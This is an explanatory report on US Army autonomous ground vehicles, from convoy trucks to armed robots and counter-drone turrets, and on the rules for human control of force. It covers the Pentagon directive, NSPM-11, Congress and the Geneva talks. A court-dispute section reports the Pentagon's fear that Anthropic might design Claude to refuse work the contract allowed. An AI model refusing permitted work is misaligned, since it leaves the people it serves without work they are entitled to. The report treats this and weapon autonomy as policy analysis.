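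Tadjdeh (2022) reported in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* that "safe harbor" software controls how a follower truck responds if its sensors fail or someone attacks it. She does not say which response the Army chose. Stopping is the obvious one, though a stopped truck holds up those behind it and splits the column. A soldier can then take over, drive the truck around the obstacle and return it to the route.

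Losing the lead truck is a bigger problem. Any truck can become the new leader because they all carry the same kit, according to Jim Frelk, an executive at Robotic Research, which supplied the software and later became Forterra. But the new leader needs a driver. If a mine disables the only crewed vehicle, its soldiers must move to another truck, if they can, or the convoy's escort must supply a driver.

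A long column also needs help more often than a single truck. By the formula given earlier, with one intervention every 400 kilometres, a lone vehicle has a 90 percent chance of finishing a 40-kilometre trip without help. Nine followers drive a combined 360 kilometres on that trip, so the chance that none needs help is exp(−360/400), or 41 percent. With four followers it is 67 percent. These odds are easier to accept than they would be for a robot alone in enemy territory, because the lead crew is close enough to help.

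The research organisation RAND compared three ways to automate a convoy. The Army could take everyone out of the trucks, keep a crew only in the lead truck, or keep one soldier in the driver's seat of each following truck to watch the software. RAND considered the third option a bridge to the other two, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020). This option would put 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk, a modest reduction, but it would keep someone on board to respond if the truck loses the trail.

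### What the leader-follower trials found

The Army had tested convoy following before it gave the trucks to a regular unit. Lockheed Martin told Transport Topics that its earlier system had covered more than 55,000 test miles (*Army Tests Autonomous Truck Driving Systems*). One soldier-driven truck led three or four others. In 2018 the Army gave Robotic Research a three-year contract worth $49.7 million to supply kits for a new effort, Expedient Leader Follower.

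The Army first planned to give 30 self-driving trucks each to a company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and another at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, according to *Autonomous Convoy Tech Moves*. Each company would have one platoon with the self-driving kits and one without, so the Army could see whether the kits improved performance. It expected to begin limited production in fiscal 2021.

Instead, the Army fitted all 60 trucks of the Fort Polk company, the 41st Transportation Company, and began a year-long trial there in September 2020. That left no ordinary platoon in the company for comparison. In *The Future is now at JRTC*, Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021) wrote that one truck could lead four others by day or night, on or off road, and that the trucks performed as if each had a full crew. Johnson commanded the company and Overton led the Army's work on the requirement, so both knew the system well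 but had reasons to present it favourably.

Other accounts describe longer columns. Military Times called one crewed truck with nine followers typical, while Frelk spoke of seven or eight vehicles in a convoy. Johnson and colleagues are probably right about the trial, because they describe nine followers as a goal for the 2030s.

By September 2021 the convoys at Fort Polk had driven at least 2,000 miles without drivers. If that total combines the mileage of every truck, the average is about 33 miles per truck. Hormann reported that three types of vehicle covered more than 3,000 additional miles in robotic testing at an Army experiment in Arizona that autumn. These accounts do not include how often soldiers had to intervene or how much more cargo the trucks delivered.

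The trial was more useful for improving the controls. Soldiers asked for grid lines on the cameras they used for remote driving, and engineers added them within 90 days. Engineers later enabled the trucks to form a column, park in a line and reverse with trailers.

Johnson and colleagues wrote that the Army wanted to protect its soldiers and move more supplies, not reduce the number of soldiers in its truck companies. Soldiers no longer needed in the trucks could rest, guard the convoy or take over when the trucks came back, so that the trucks could run around the clock. The Army planned to fit the kits to all six of its active-duty companies with this type of truck.

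The Army dropped that plan. It began winding down the effort in 2023 and sent the trucks back to the fleet without the kits, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). It wanted commercial software instead. The trials had shown that uncrewed trucks could follow a leader, but they never produced a public measurement of the extra supplies that were supposed to justify the cost.

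### The transport truck and the current efforts

The replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, or ATV-S. It uses the same heavy cargo truck, the Palletized Load System. Besides following a convoy, the truck can now drive a route planned in advance, or a soldier can steer it by remote control. If the system works as intended, a convoy would no longer need a crewed truck at the front.

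In December 2023 the Army awarded $14.8 million to Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics for four prototypes each (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). Two of the firms would then enter formal tests, and one would equip a first unit. The plan allowed for 41 prototypes in all, about two-thirds of the trucks in an Army company.

Carnegie and Forterra reached the second phase, and Carnegie won. In June 2026 the Army asked Carnegie alone to propose a ten-year production contract, according to the copy of the notice in SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army wants to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027 (about the end of March 2027). The Army had previously aimed for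 early fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*.

That is faster than the Army's last schedule but slower than its first. When the Army invited companies to compete, it wanted the winners to be able to convert 50 or more trucks within 30 months of an award, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Thirty months after the awards, it was only asking Carnegie for a production proposal.

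Major General Michelle Donahue, who ran the Army's logistics centre, expected the trucks to let a company sustain 50 percent more deliveries. This is plausible if the trucks spend much of the day parked while their drivers sleep. At the same speed, a truck that runs 12 hours a day would need to run 18 to carry 50 percent more. But loading crews, fuel supplies and maintenance would have to keep up, and the gain would shrink each time a truck stopped to wait for help.

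The table lists this programme with the Army's other current efforts.

| Effort | Companies | Known value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous transport truck | Carnegie Robotics | $14.8 million in first awards to three firms | Prototypes to a unit by mid fiscal 2027 |
| Commercial driving software | Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI | About $15.5 million | Evaluation planned for May 2026, no published result |
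| Project Sustainment | AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics, Stratom | Not published | Prototypes under 18-month contracts |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go, Overland AI | Not published | Unit assessment in early 2027 |
| Pacific resupply | Up to six firms | Up to $2 million each | Operational assessment after refinements |
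| Engineer breaching | Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA, Overland AI | Not published | Unit assessment in early 2027 |

The Army signed agreements for commercial driving software to learn how reliable such software is. On August 27, 2025, it hired Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to put their software on its light infantry trucks, and soldiers were to evaluate the results in May 2026, as John (2025) reported in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. In December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the firms could bring any vehicle they liked. That made it easier for them to show their best work but harder to compare the software, because a better suspension can make the same software look more capable.

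By early December 2026 the Army had not published the outcome. It chose Forterra and Overland AI for other projects in July and August, so it evidently had not lost confidence in them. It did not choose Scout AI either time, but the company may not have applied.

### Carrying supplies to the front

Heavy trucks carry supplies most of the way, and smaller robots are meant to finish the trip. Project Sustainment covers medium-sized vehicles for dangerous delivery routes. American Rheinmetall, with Forterra as a partner, will provide four hybrid vehicles to carry supplies to and from the front for company-sized units, according to FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment*. HDT has proposed a six-wheeled hybrid. Among the other firms, Carnegie offers navigation sensors and Stratom offers automatic cargo handling, according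 to FW MAG's *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*.

Infantry Last Tactical Mile covers the final stretch to soldiers in close combat. John (2026) reported in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* that the robots must also carry casualties back and extend the radio network. Extending the network could help with lost links, because a vehicle parked on a hill can relay signals to others beyond it.

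The Army has bought a smaller carrier before. General Dynamics delivered 16 of its robotic "mules" in 2022, according to Luber and Navas. The Army required a vehicle that could carry 1,000 pounds for a squad of nine and cover 60 miles in under 72 hours. That averages less than one mile per hour, so endurance mattered more than speed.

The November 2026 trials in Hawaii showed that choosing a power source is difficult. Batteries are quiet, but they are hard to ship across the Pacific and perform poorly in Arctic cold, so some soldiers preferred engines that burn the Army's standard fuel, according to MeriTalk. Engines are noisy, which matters when a robot is approaching a hidden position. The companies had about 45 days to improve their machines, and the Army expected to buy from at most three companies.

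A Forterra spokesperson told Military Times that the company had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers from the front (*Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, 2026). She did not say how many attempts had failed or how much of the driving was autonomous.

### Opening a path through a minefield

Breaching means opening a lane through mines, ditches and wire so that other troops can pass. Engineers often have to do it in view of an enemy who has already aimed weapons at the spot. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to automate the work, as John (2026) reported in *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*. The companies proposed adapted commercial machines and purpose-built robots. An Army unit is to assess the machines in early 2027, before the Army decides whether to order production.

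Forterra's machine is a Ford F-250 pickup that drives itself or takes commands from an operator. It fires a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across the minefield. The blast sets off the mines, and the truck drives through.

This truck is only loosely "unarmed", since its line charge can kill anyone near it. The directive excludes unguided munitions such as line charges, so the Army could probably automate the decision to launch one without senior review. It would have good reason to keep a human in charge of the launch, because its own engineers may be working nearby.

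A charge has a fixed length, and people inspect the ground before using it, so the decision to use it is simpler than choosing a target in a moving battle. But the operator of a robot sent far ahead may see the lane only through its cameras, and would then miss any civilian or friendly soldier they don't show.

### The Marine Corps buys first

In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, while most of the Army's efforts were still at the prototype stage. The contract is worth nearly $20 million, and the Marine Corps will use the vehicles in air-defence missions (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*).

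Whether it was the first depends on what "autonomous" means. The Marines were already getting ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed truck that carries anti-ship missiles and uses Forterra's self-driving software. Luber and Navas described it in 2025 as one of the Pentagon's only autonomous vehicles in production.

The Marines' purchases suggest that self-driving vehicles reach production more easily when they are built for a small, specific job than as a standard truck for the whole Army. They also show that production can begin with vehicles that support or carry weapons. An air-defence unit needs to move radars, ammunition and launchers, and the directive would apply only to the launchers.

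### Safety rules and responsibility for accidents

General safety rules still apply to unarmed vehicles. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, developers list the hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, and get an official to accept the remaining risk. Greater risks need a more senior official. The Army also tests software before soldiers use it. In April 2021, an upgrade for the Fort Polk trucks was in safety testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground (Wakefield, 2021, *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*).

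Bases add their own limits. At Fort Benning, people first drive the commercial cars to map the approved routes. The companies must then test each car with a safety driver before it can run with no one inside, and the routes exclude the airfield, ammunition points and tactical compounds, according to *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026). These precautions suit a base, where the Army controls the roads, but in combat it cannot map every route beforehand or always keep civilians away.

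The Federal Tort Claims Act generally lets a civilian injured by an Army vehicle in the United States seek compensation from the government if a federal employee on duty was negligent. The act does not cover claims that arise from wartime combat or abroad. A 1950 Supreme Court decision generally bars soldiers from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

Self-driving vehicles make it harder to determine who was negligent. A convoy commander who sent uncrewed trucks through a crowded village might be at fault, as might an official who approved software with a known defect. If neither was careless, the victim might have to sue the contractor. A contractor can defend itself by showing that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product met them, and that it warned of dangers it knew about. That defence may be weaker for commercial software,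 because the Army buys it partly to avoid writing detailed specifications.

RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) warned that pressure to use automated trucks might grow before the Army had solved their problems, and urged the Army to prepare accurate assessments of the trucks' readiness. Luber and Navas have since added to that pressure by calling on the Pentagon to stop starting programmes for ground vehicles without autonomous capabilities and to field hundreds of autonomous ones by fiscal 2028. They make a good case that waiting also leads to deaths, since soldiers keep driving dangerous routes. But without published intervention rates, nobody outside the Army can tell whether waiting or fielding the vehicles early would lead to more deaths.

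### From an unarmed vehicle to an armed one

Much of the technology in an unarmed self-driving vehicle would work equally well in an armed one. By 2021 the Army had used the leader-follower kit on 21 types of vehicle, and soldiers had tried it on the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Frelk said the same kit was going onto "weaponized systems" and called the convoy work a springboard to combat vehicles. Forterra has since agreed to work with BAE Systems on a self-driving armoured vehicle, and with Oshkosh and the missile maker Raytheon on another called DeepFires, according to SAE International's *How Forterra Is Enabling Modular Military Vehicle Autonomy* (2026).

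Some designers plan for weapons from the start. Hypercraft makes the new Razorback, which Forterra's software drives. Forterra's growth chief said the vehicle could carry many weapons "without modification". NextGen Defense reports that Carnegie is to supply the driving software and fit the non-weapon payloads for AM General's M-MET, a carrier based on a Humvee chassis, while Textron handles the weapons payload.

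The same model of vehicle has already been used both for support work and to carry a weapon. In early 2026 four of Overland AI's ULTRA vehicles spent a month with an Army brigade in Louisiana, carrying supplies, scouting and countering drones, according to ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026). Weeks later, an ULTRA in Morocco gave covering fire from a remotely operated weapon station while another blew a gap in a wire obstacle. The account of the Moroccan exercise comes from Overland AI (2026), which had a product to sell but little reason to make up the weapon's use.

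Besides driving software, an armed self-driving vehicle needs a stable gun mount, a sight, ammunition and a safe way to fire, as the trouble with SWORDS showed. Software that detects people in order to steer around them could be used to point a gun at them, but it cannot determine whether they are enemies. Target recognition is a separate product that needs its own training data and tests.

Adding a weapon would also bring the vehicle under the directive, though the Army would need senior approval only if software chose the targets and no exemption applied. Luber and Navas expect that most armed vehicles will not need this approval, with software driving the vehicle to a vantage point and a person then operating the weapon. The remotely operated gun in Morocco fits their description.

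Defence against drones makes it harder to separate unarmed vehicles from armed ones. In August 2026 drones attacked Forterra's breaching truck during an exercise at Fort Bragg. Military Times reported that an "automated turret" on the truck destroyed them while the truck drove itself. In an earlier report on a trial at the same base, the magazine described an anti-drone turret that needed human authorisation to fire. If both reports describe the same turret, "automated" may refer only to finding the drones and aiming.

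Either way, the Army probably did not need a senior review for the exercise, because even a turret that fired by itself under supervision could qualify for the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

There is a strong case for putting such a turret on supply trucks and breaching machines, because drones will attack them and they may have no soldiers aboard to fight back. The Army is therefore more likely to end up with an autonomous weapon by trying to protect its vehicles than by deciding to send armed robots to hunt for targets. A turret that fires only at small, fast drones is fairly easy to justify. But once it is on the truck, the Army could perhaps make it fire at vehicles too mostly by changing the software and ammunition, and on the broad reading of "defending" it could claim that the turret was still exempt.

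## Who can change the rule on human control

The rule on human judgment over the use of force comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Congress has never passed into law. Pentagon officials can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the president can order them to do so. Congress can override the directive by statute. Companies can refuse to sell software for certain weapons, and a treaty could bind the United States if it joined. People tried all of these approaches in 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that the directive's text had changed.

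The Army can also set itself stricter limits than the directive requires, such as the palm switch on ATLAS, and drop them later as long as its weapons still meet the directive.

### Orders from the Pentagon and the president

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

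The order concerns contracts and leaves the directive in place. If the Army bought target-recognition software on these terms, the supplier could not forbid the Army from connecting it to a gun that fires on its own. Under the directive, the gun would still need senior approval unless it was exempt. But limiting the software to "lawful" uses rules out less than the directive does, because no American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon later relaxed the directive, the contract would not stop the Army from using the software in ways the directive had restricted.

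On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It also requires a review of the directive every year.

As of December 4, three months after the deadline, no news outlet had reported a new edition of the directive. In late October, Outlook India still described the existing one as American policy. The Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the only edition the public can read dates from 2018, according to NDTV. A new directive would be harder to keep from Congress, because the Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

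The memorandum contains reasons both to loosen the directive and to tighten it. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some Pentagon leaders already regarded senior review as a barrier. But agencies must also test AI rigorously and ensure that it is designed to be reliable and controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the policy as a way to give soldiers the best AI while ensuring its responsible use. But in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

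The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It refers to human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A gun that fires without a soldier's approval would meet that definition if a soldier could watch it and stop it.

The memorandum's definition requires only that AI be "designed to be" controllable, so it leaves the same loophole for jammed weapons as the directive's definition of operator supervision. Without those words, it could be strict for a jammed robot, since nobody can monitor or correct a gun whose link has failed.

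A new edition could therefore loosen or tighten the rules for armed ground robots. The Pentagon could abolish senior review, or extend the exemption for defensive weapons that attack equipment to those that attack people. It could instead restore the 2012 clause on lost communications and specify that "defending" a robot means shooting down only what is already heading for it. Those two changes would take a few sentences and settle the most important uncertainties for the Army's robots. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

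Annual reviews of the rule would let the Pentagon correct mistakes sooner. The 2012 edition lasted more than ten years, during which even senior officers misunderstood it. But a robot takes several years to develop, so it might pass its first senior review under one set of rules and have to meet different ones before fielding. Each annual review would also give the administration in office a chance to weaken the rule. Presidential policy is no more permanent, since NSPM-11 revoked a memorandum that President Biden had issued less than two years earlier.

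Hegseth can also change procedures by memo. In November 2026 he issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing could bring anti-drone turrets to the Army's vehicles sooner, and the directive on human control may already exempt many of them from senior review.

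### Congress and the 2027 defense act

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. Its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027, which it approved on June 10, 2026, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

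According to Liang, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only categorical ban concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The table shows how its other main requirements could affect an armed ground robot.

| Senate committee's requirement | Possible effect on an armed ground robot |
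|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | A gun that picks its own targets would need a way for someone to watch it |
| A means to intervene or end an engagement | The robot would need a stop command, and perhaps an automatic cut-off if the link fails |
| A fail-safe that allows manual control | A soldier could take over the gun if its software failed |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Investigators could check why the gun chose a particular truck |
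| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The Pentagon could compare faults across different robots |
| Senior review in law | The Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by itself |

The first two requirements matter most for a robot under jamming. If Congress meant that an operator must be able to intervene throughout an engagement, a robot that had lost its link would not be allowed to attack a target it had found by itself. If a radio and a stop button were enough, the Army could keep almost any design it could use today. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not settle which reading is right, because a commander could accept responsibility before sending the robot out.

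Records would help establish who was at fault for a wrong shot, but only if they survived. An enemy who destroys a robot may destroy its records too. Sending the records back during the battle would use radio capacity that the operator needs for video, and jamming could interrupt the transfer.

A repository could have helped explain the uncommanded movements of SWORDS, but only if it covered remote-controlled guns as well as autonomous ones. It would also help with self-driving vehicles if the Army had to report their near misses. But outsiders could calculate how often the vehicles fail only if Congress made the entries public.

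The committee would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would have to take on this extra work with far fewer people.

Putting the review into law could also preserve its weaknesses. If Congress copied the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles without defining "defending", the Army could still interpret the word broadly. The Pentagon could adopt a stricter policy, but it could not change the wording of the statute.

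The House version is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but would leave more decisions to the department. For the Army's robots, it would mainly repeat an instruction the president has already given.

Neither version was law by early December. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but a July 14 vote to begin considering it in the full Senate failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes. The House narrowly passed its own version on July 22. Most Democrats opposed that bill because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which Senate Republican leaders said did not have enough support to pass.

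Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. The outgoing Congress can still pass a compromise, but if it does not finish by January 3, 2027, the bills expire and the new Congress must start again, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating in mid-November. The talks were continuing on November 28, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026), published that day.

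Total defense spending is a bigger obstacle to a deal than autonomous weapons. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls it the hardest issue, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the spending bill together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

If the bills expire, the Senate committee's text may well return, because Reed, who helped write it, is in line to chair the committee. His party would still need help to pass it. Democrats and their allies had won at least 55 Senate seats by November 12, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto.

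Congress also affects the Army's robots through funding. The temporary spending law that runs until December 11 generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. This can delay unarmed trucks as well as autonomous guns.

### Limits in suppliers' contracts

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can set a stricter limit than the directive does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this, and the dispute led to two lawsuits.

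Anthropic said in court that the Pentagon began using its model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

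Anthropic considered those two uses unsafe. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. On February 27, 2026, the administration barred federal contractors from using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In March Hegseth sent the company formal notices under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

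The courts reached opposite results. In California on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the Pentagon's risk assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works. The government had not given Anthropic a chance to correct the misunderstanding before acting.

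On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the contract allowed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

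The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of December 4, no decision had been reported.

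The California judgment was largely about retaliation and fair procedure, and the Washington ruling was mainly about the scope of a procurement law. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful.

The designation probably has little direct effect on ground robots, because Anthropic is not among the companies the Army has announced as suppliers of driving software for its vehicles. A contractor that had planned to use Claude to write or check a robot's code for the Pentagon would have to use other tools. The indirect effect could be larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, so a smaller firm that depends on military contracts would have good reason not to propose the same limit.

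NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The Army has a legitimate worry that a supplier could switch off a robot's software during a battle, which could kill soldiers who depended on the robot. A limit that the company discloses before the sale is different, because the Army can plan around it or buy from someone else. However, a limit built into the software might block a use that the company meant to allow. For example, a turret might not fire at a drone because its software misclassified the situation.

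Suppliers' limits are a weak substitute for a public rule. Each supplier's limits cover only its own product, and the company can drop them when it wants a contract. Voters cannot remove its executives. If several suppliers provided parts of the same robot, the Army might have to satisfy several different rules. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often its software fails, and it can act on that knowledge by refusing to sell for a particular use.

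### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, including basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

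A review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21 was supposed to build on that agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, cites diplomats who said that Russian objections over procedure had also forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

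The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

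The result does not change what the Army may do now. Humanitarian law already applies to its robots, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. A new protocol like the one the Red Cross wants would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or are unpredictable, and would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

Under such a protocol, the Army could keep a remote-controlled gun whose operator chose each target. It could probably keep an automatic turret that fired only at drones, within limits on where and how it was used. It could not send out a robot to find and shoot enemy infantry by itself. The negotiators would have to decide whether a robot that attacked tanks counted as targeting people, because its software would target a vehicle but the attack would kill the crew.

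The protocol would bind the United States only if the United States accepted it. Supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating a separate treaty, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for that. Countries did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and the United States never joined that treaty. A treaty on robots could still affect the Army without US membership if allies refused to host the banned robots or operate alongside them.

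### Flexible policy or binding law

Officials who prefer a directive to a law can argue that nobody yet knows which autonomous weapons will work or how they will fail. The Pentagon can change a definition in a directive after a bad test without waiting for Congress, which had trouble passing the defense act in 2026. And a law that bound only American forces would not restrain Russia or China.

This case is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon has been slow to use its flexibility. It took more than ten years to define "specific target group". Congress normally passes a defense act every year, so it could revise a statute about as often as NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review its directive. A statute could also treat drones, vehicles and people differently instead of setting a single rule for every weapon.

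The main argument for a law is that the department that wants the weapons currently writes the rule, interprets the exemptions and can waive the review. A president can order changes with 90 days' notice. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If Congress wrote the minimum requirements into law, a later administration would need lawmakers' agreement to remove them.

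A statute would also change what a contract for "any lawful use" allows. If Congress required a person to select every human target, the military could not lawfully use software bought under such a contract to choose people to shoot. The same limit would apply to every company, so none would need to negotiate it separately. The Pentagon would also have less reason to fear that a supplier might add its own restriction.

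The armed forces may not follow a law even if Congress passes one. The Army missed Congress's 2015 goal for uncrewed combat vehicles without any penalty. A law on human control would be stronger if Congress withheld the money to field any weapon that had not passed review. Someone would also have to inspect the tests and records, many of which the Pentagon would probably classify.

Congress could put a few minimum requirements into law and leave the technical details to the directive. The law could require that a person select any human targets, define what "defending" a robot includes, and forbid a robot that has lost its communications link from choosing new targets other than incoming drones and missiles. The directive could cover testing, training and the design of the controls, which officials need to revise more often.

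These minimums would hinder the Army little at present, because it has not publicly shown a ground robot that chooses people to shoot. They would hinder it more if a robot whose control link was jammed had to hold its fire while infantry attacked the soldiers it was protecting. Congress could allow a waiver for such emergencies, but officials would have to grant it before the battle, when they would know least about whom the robot might shoot.
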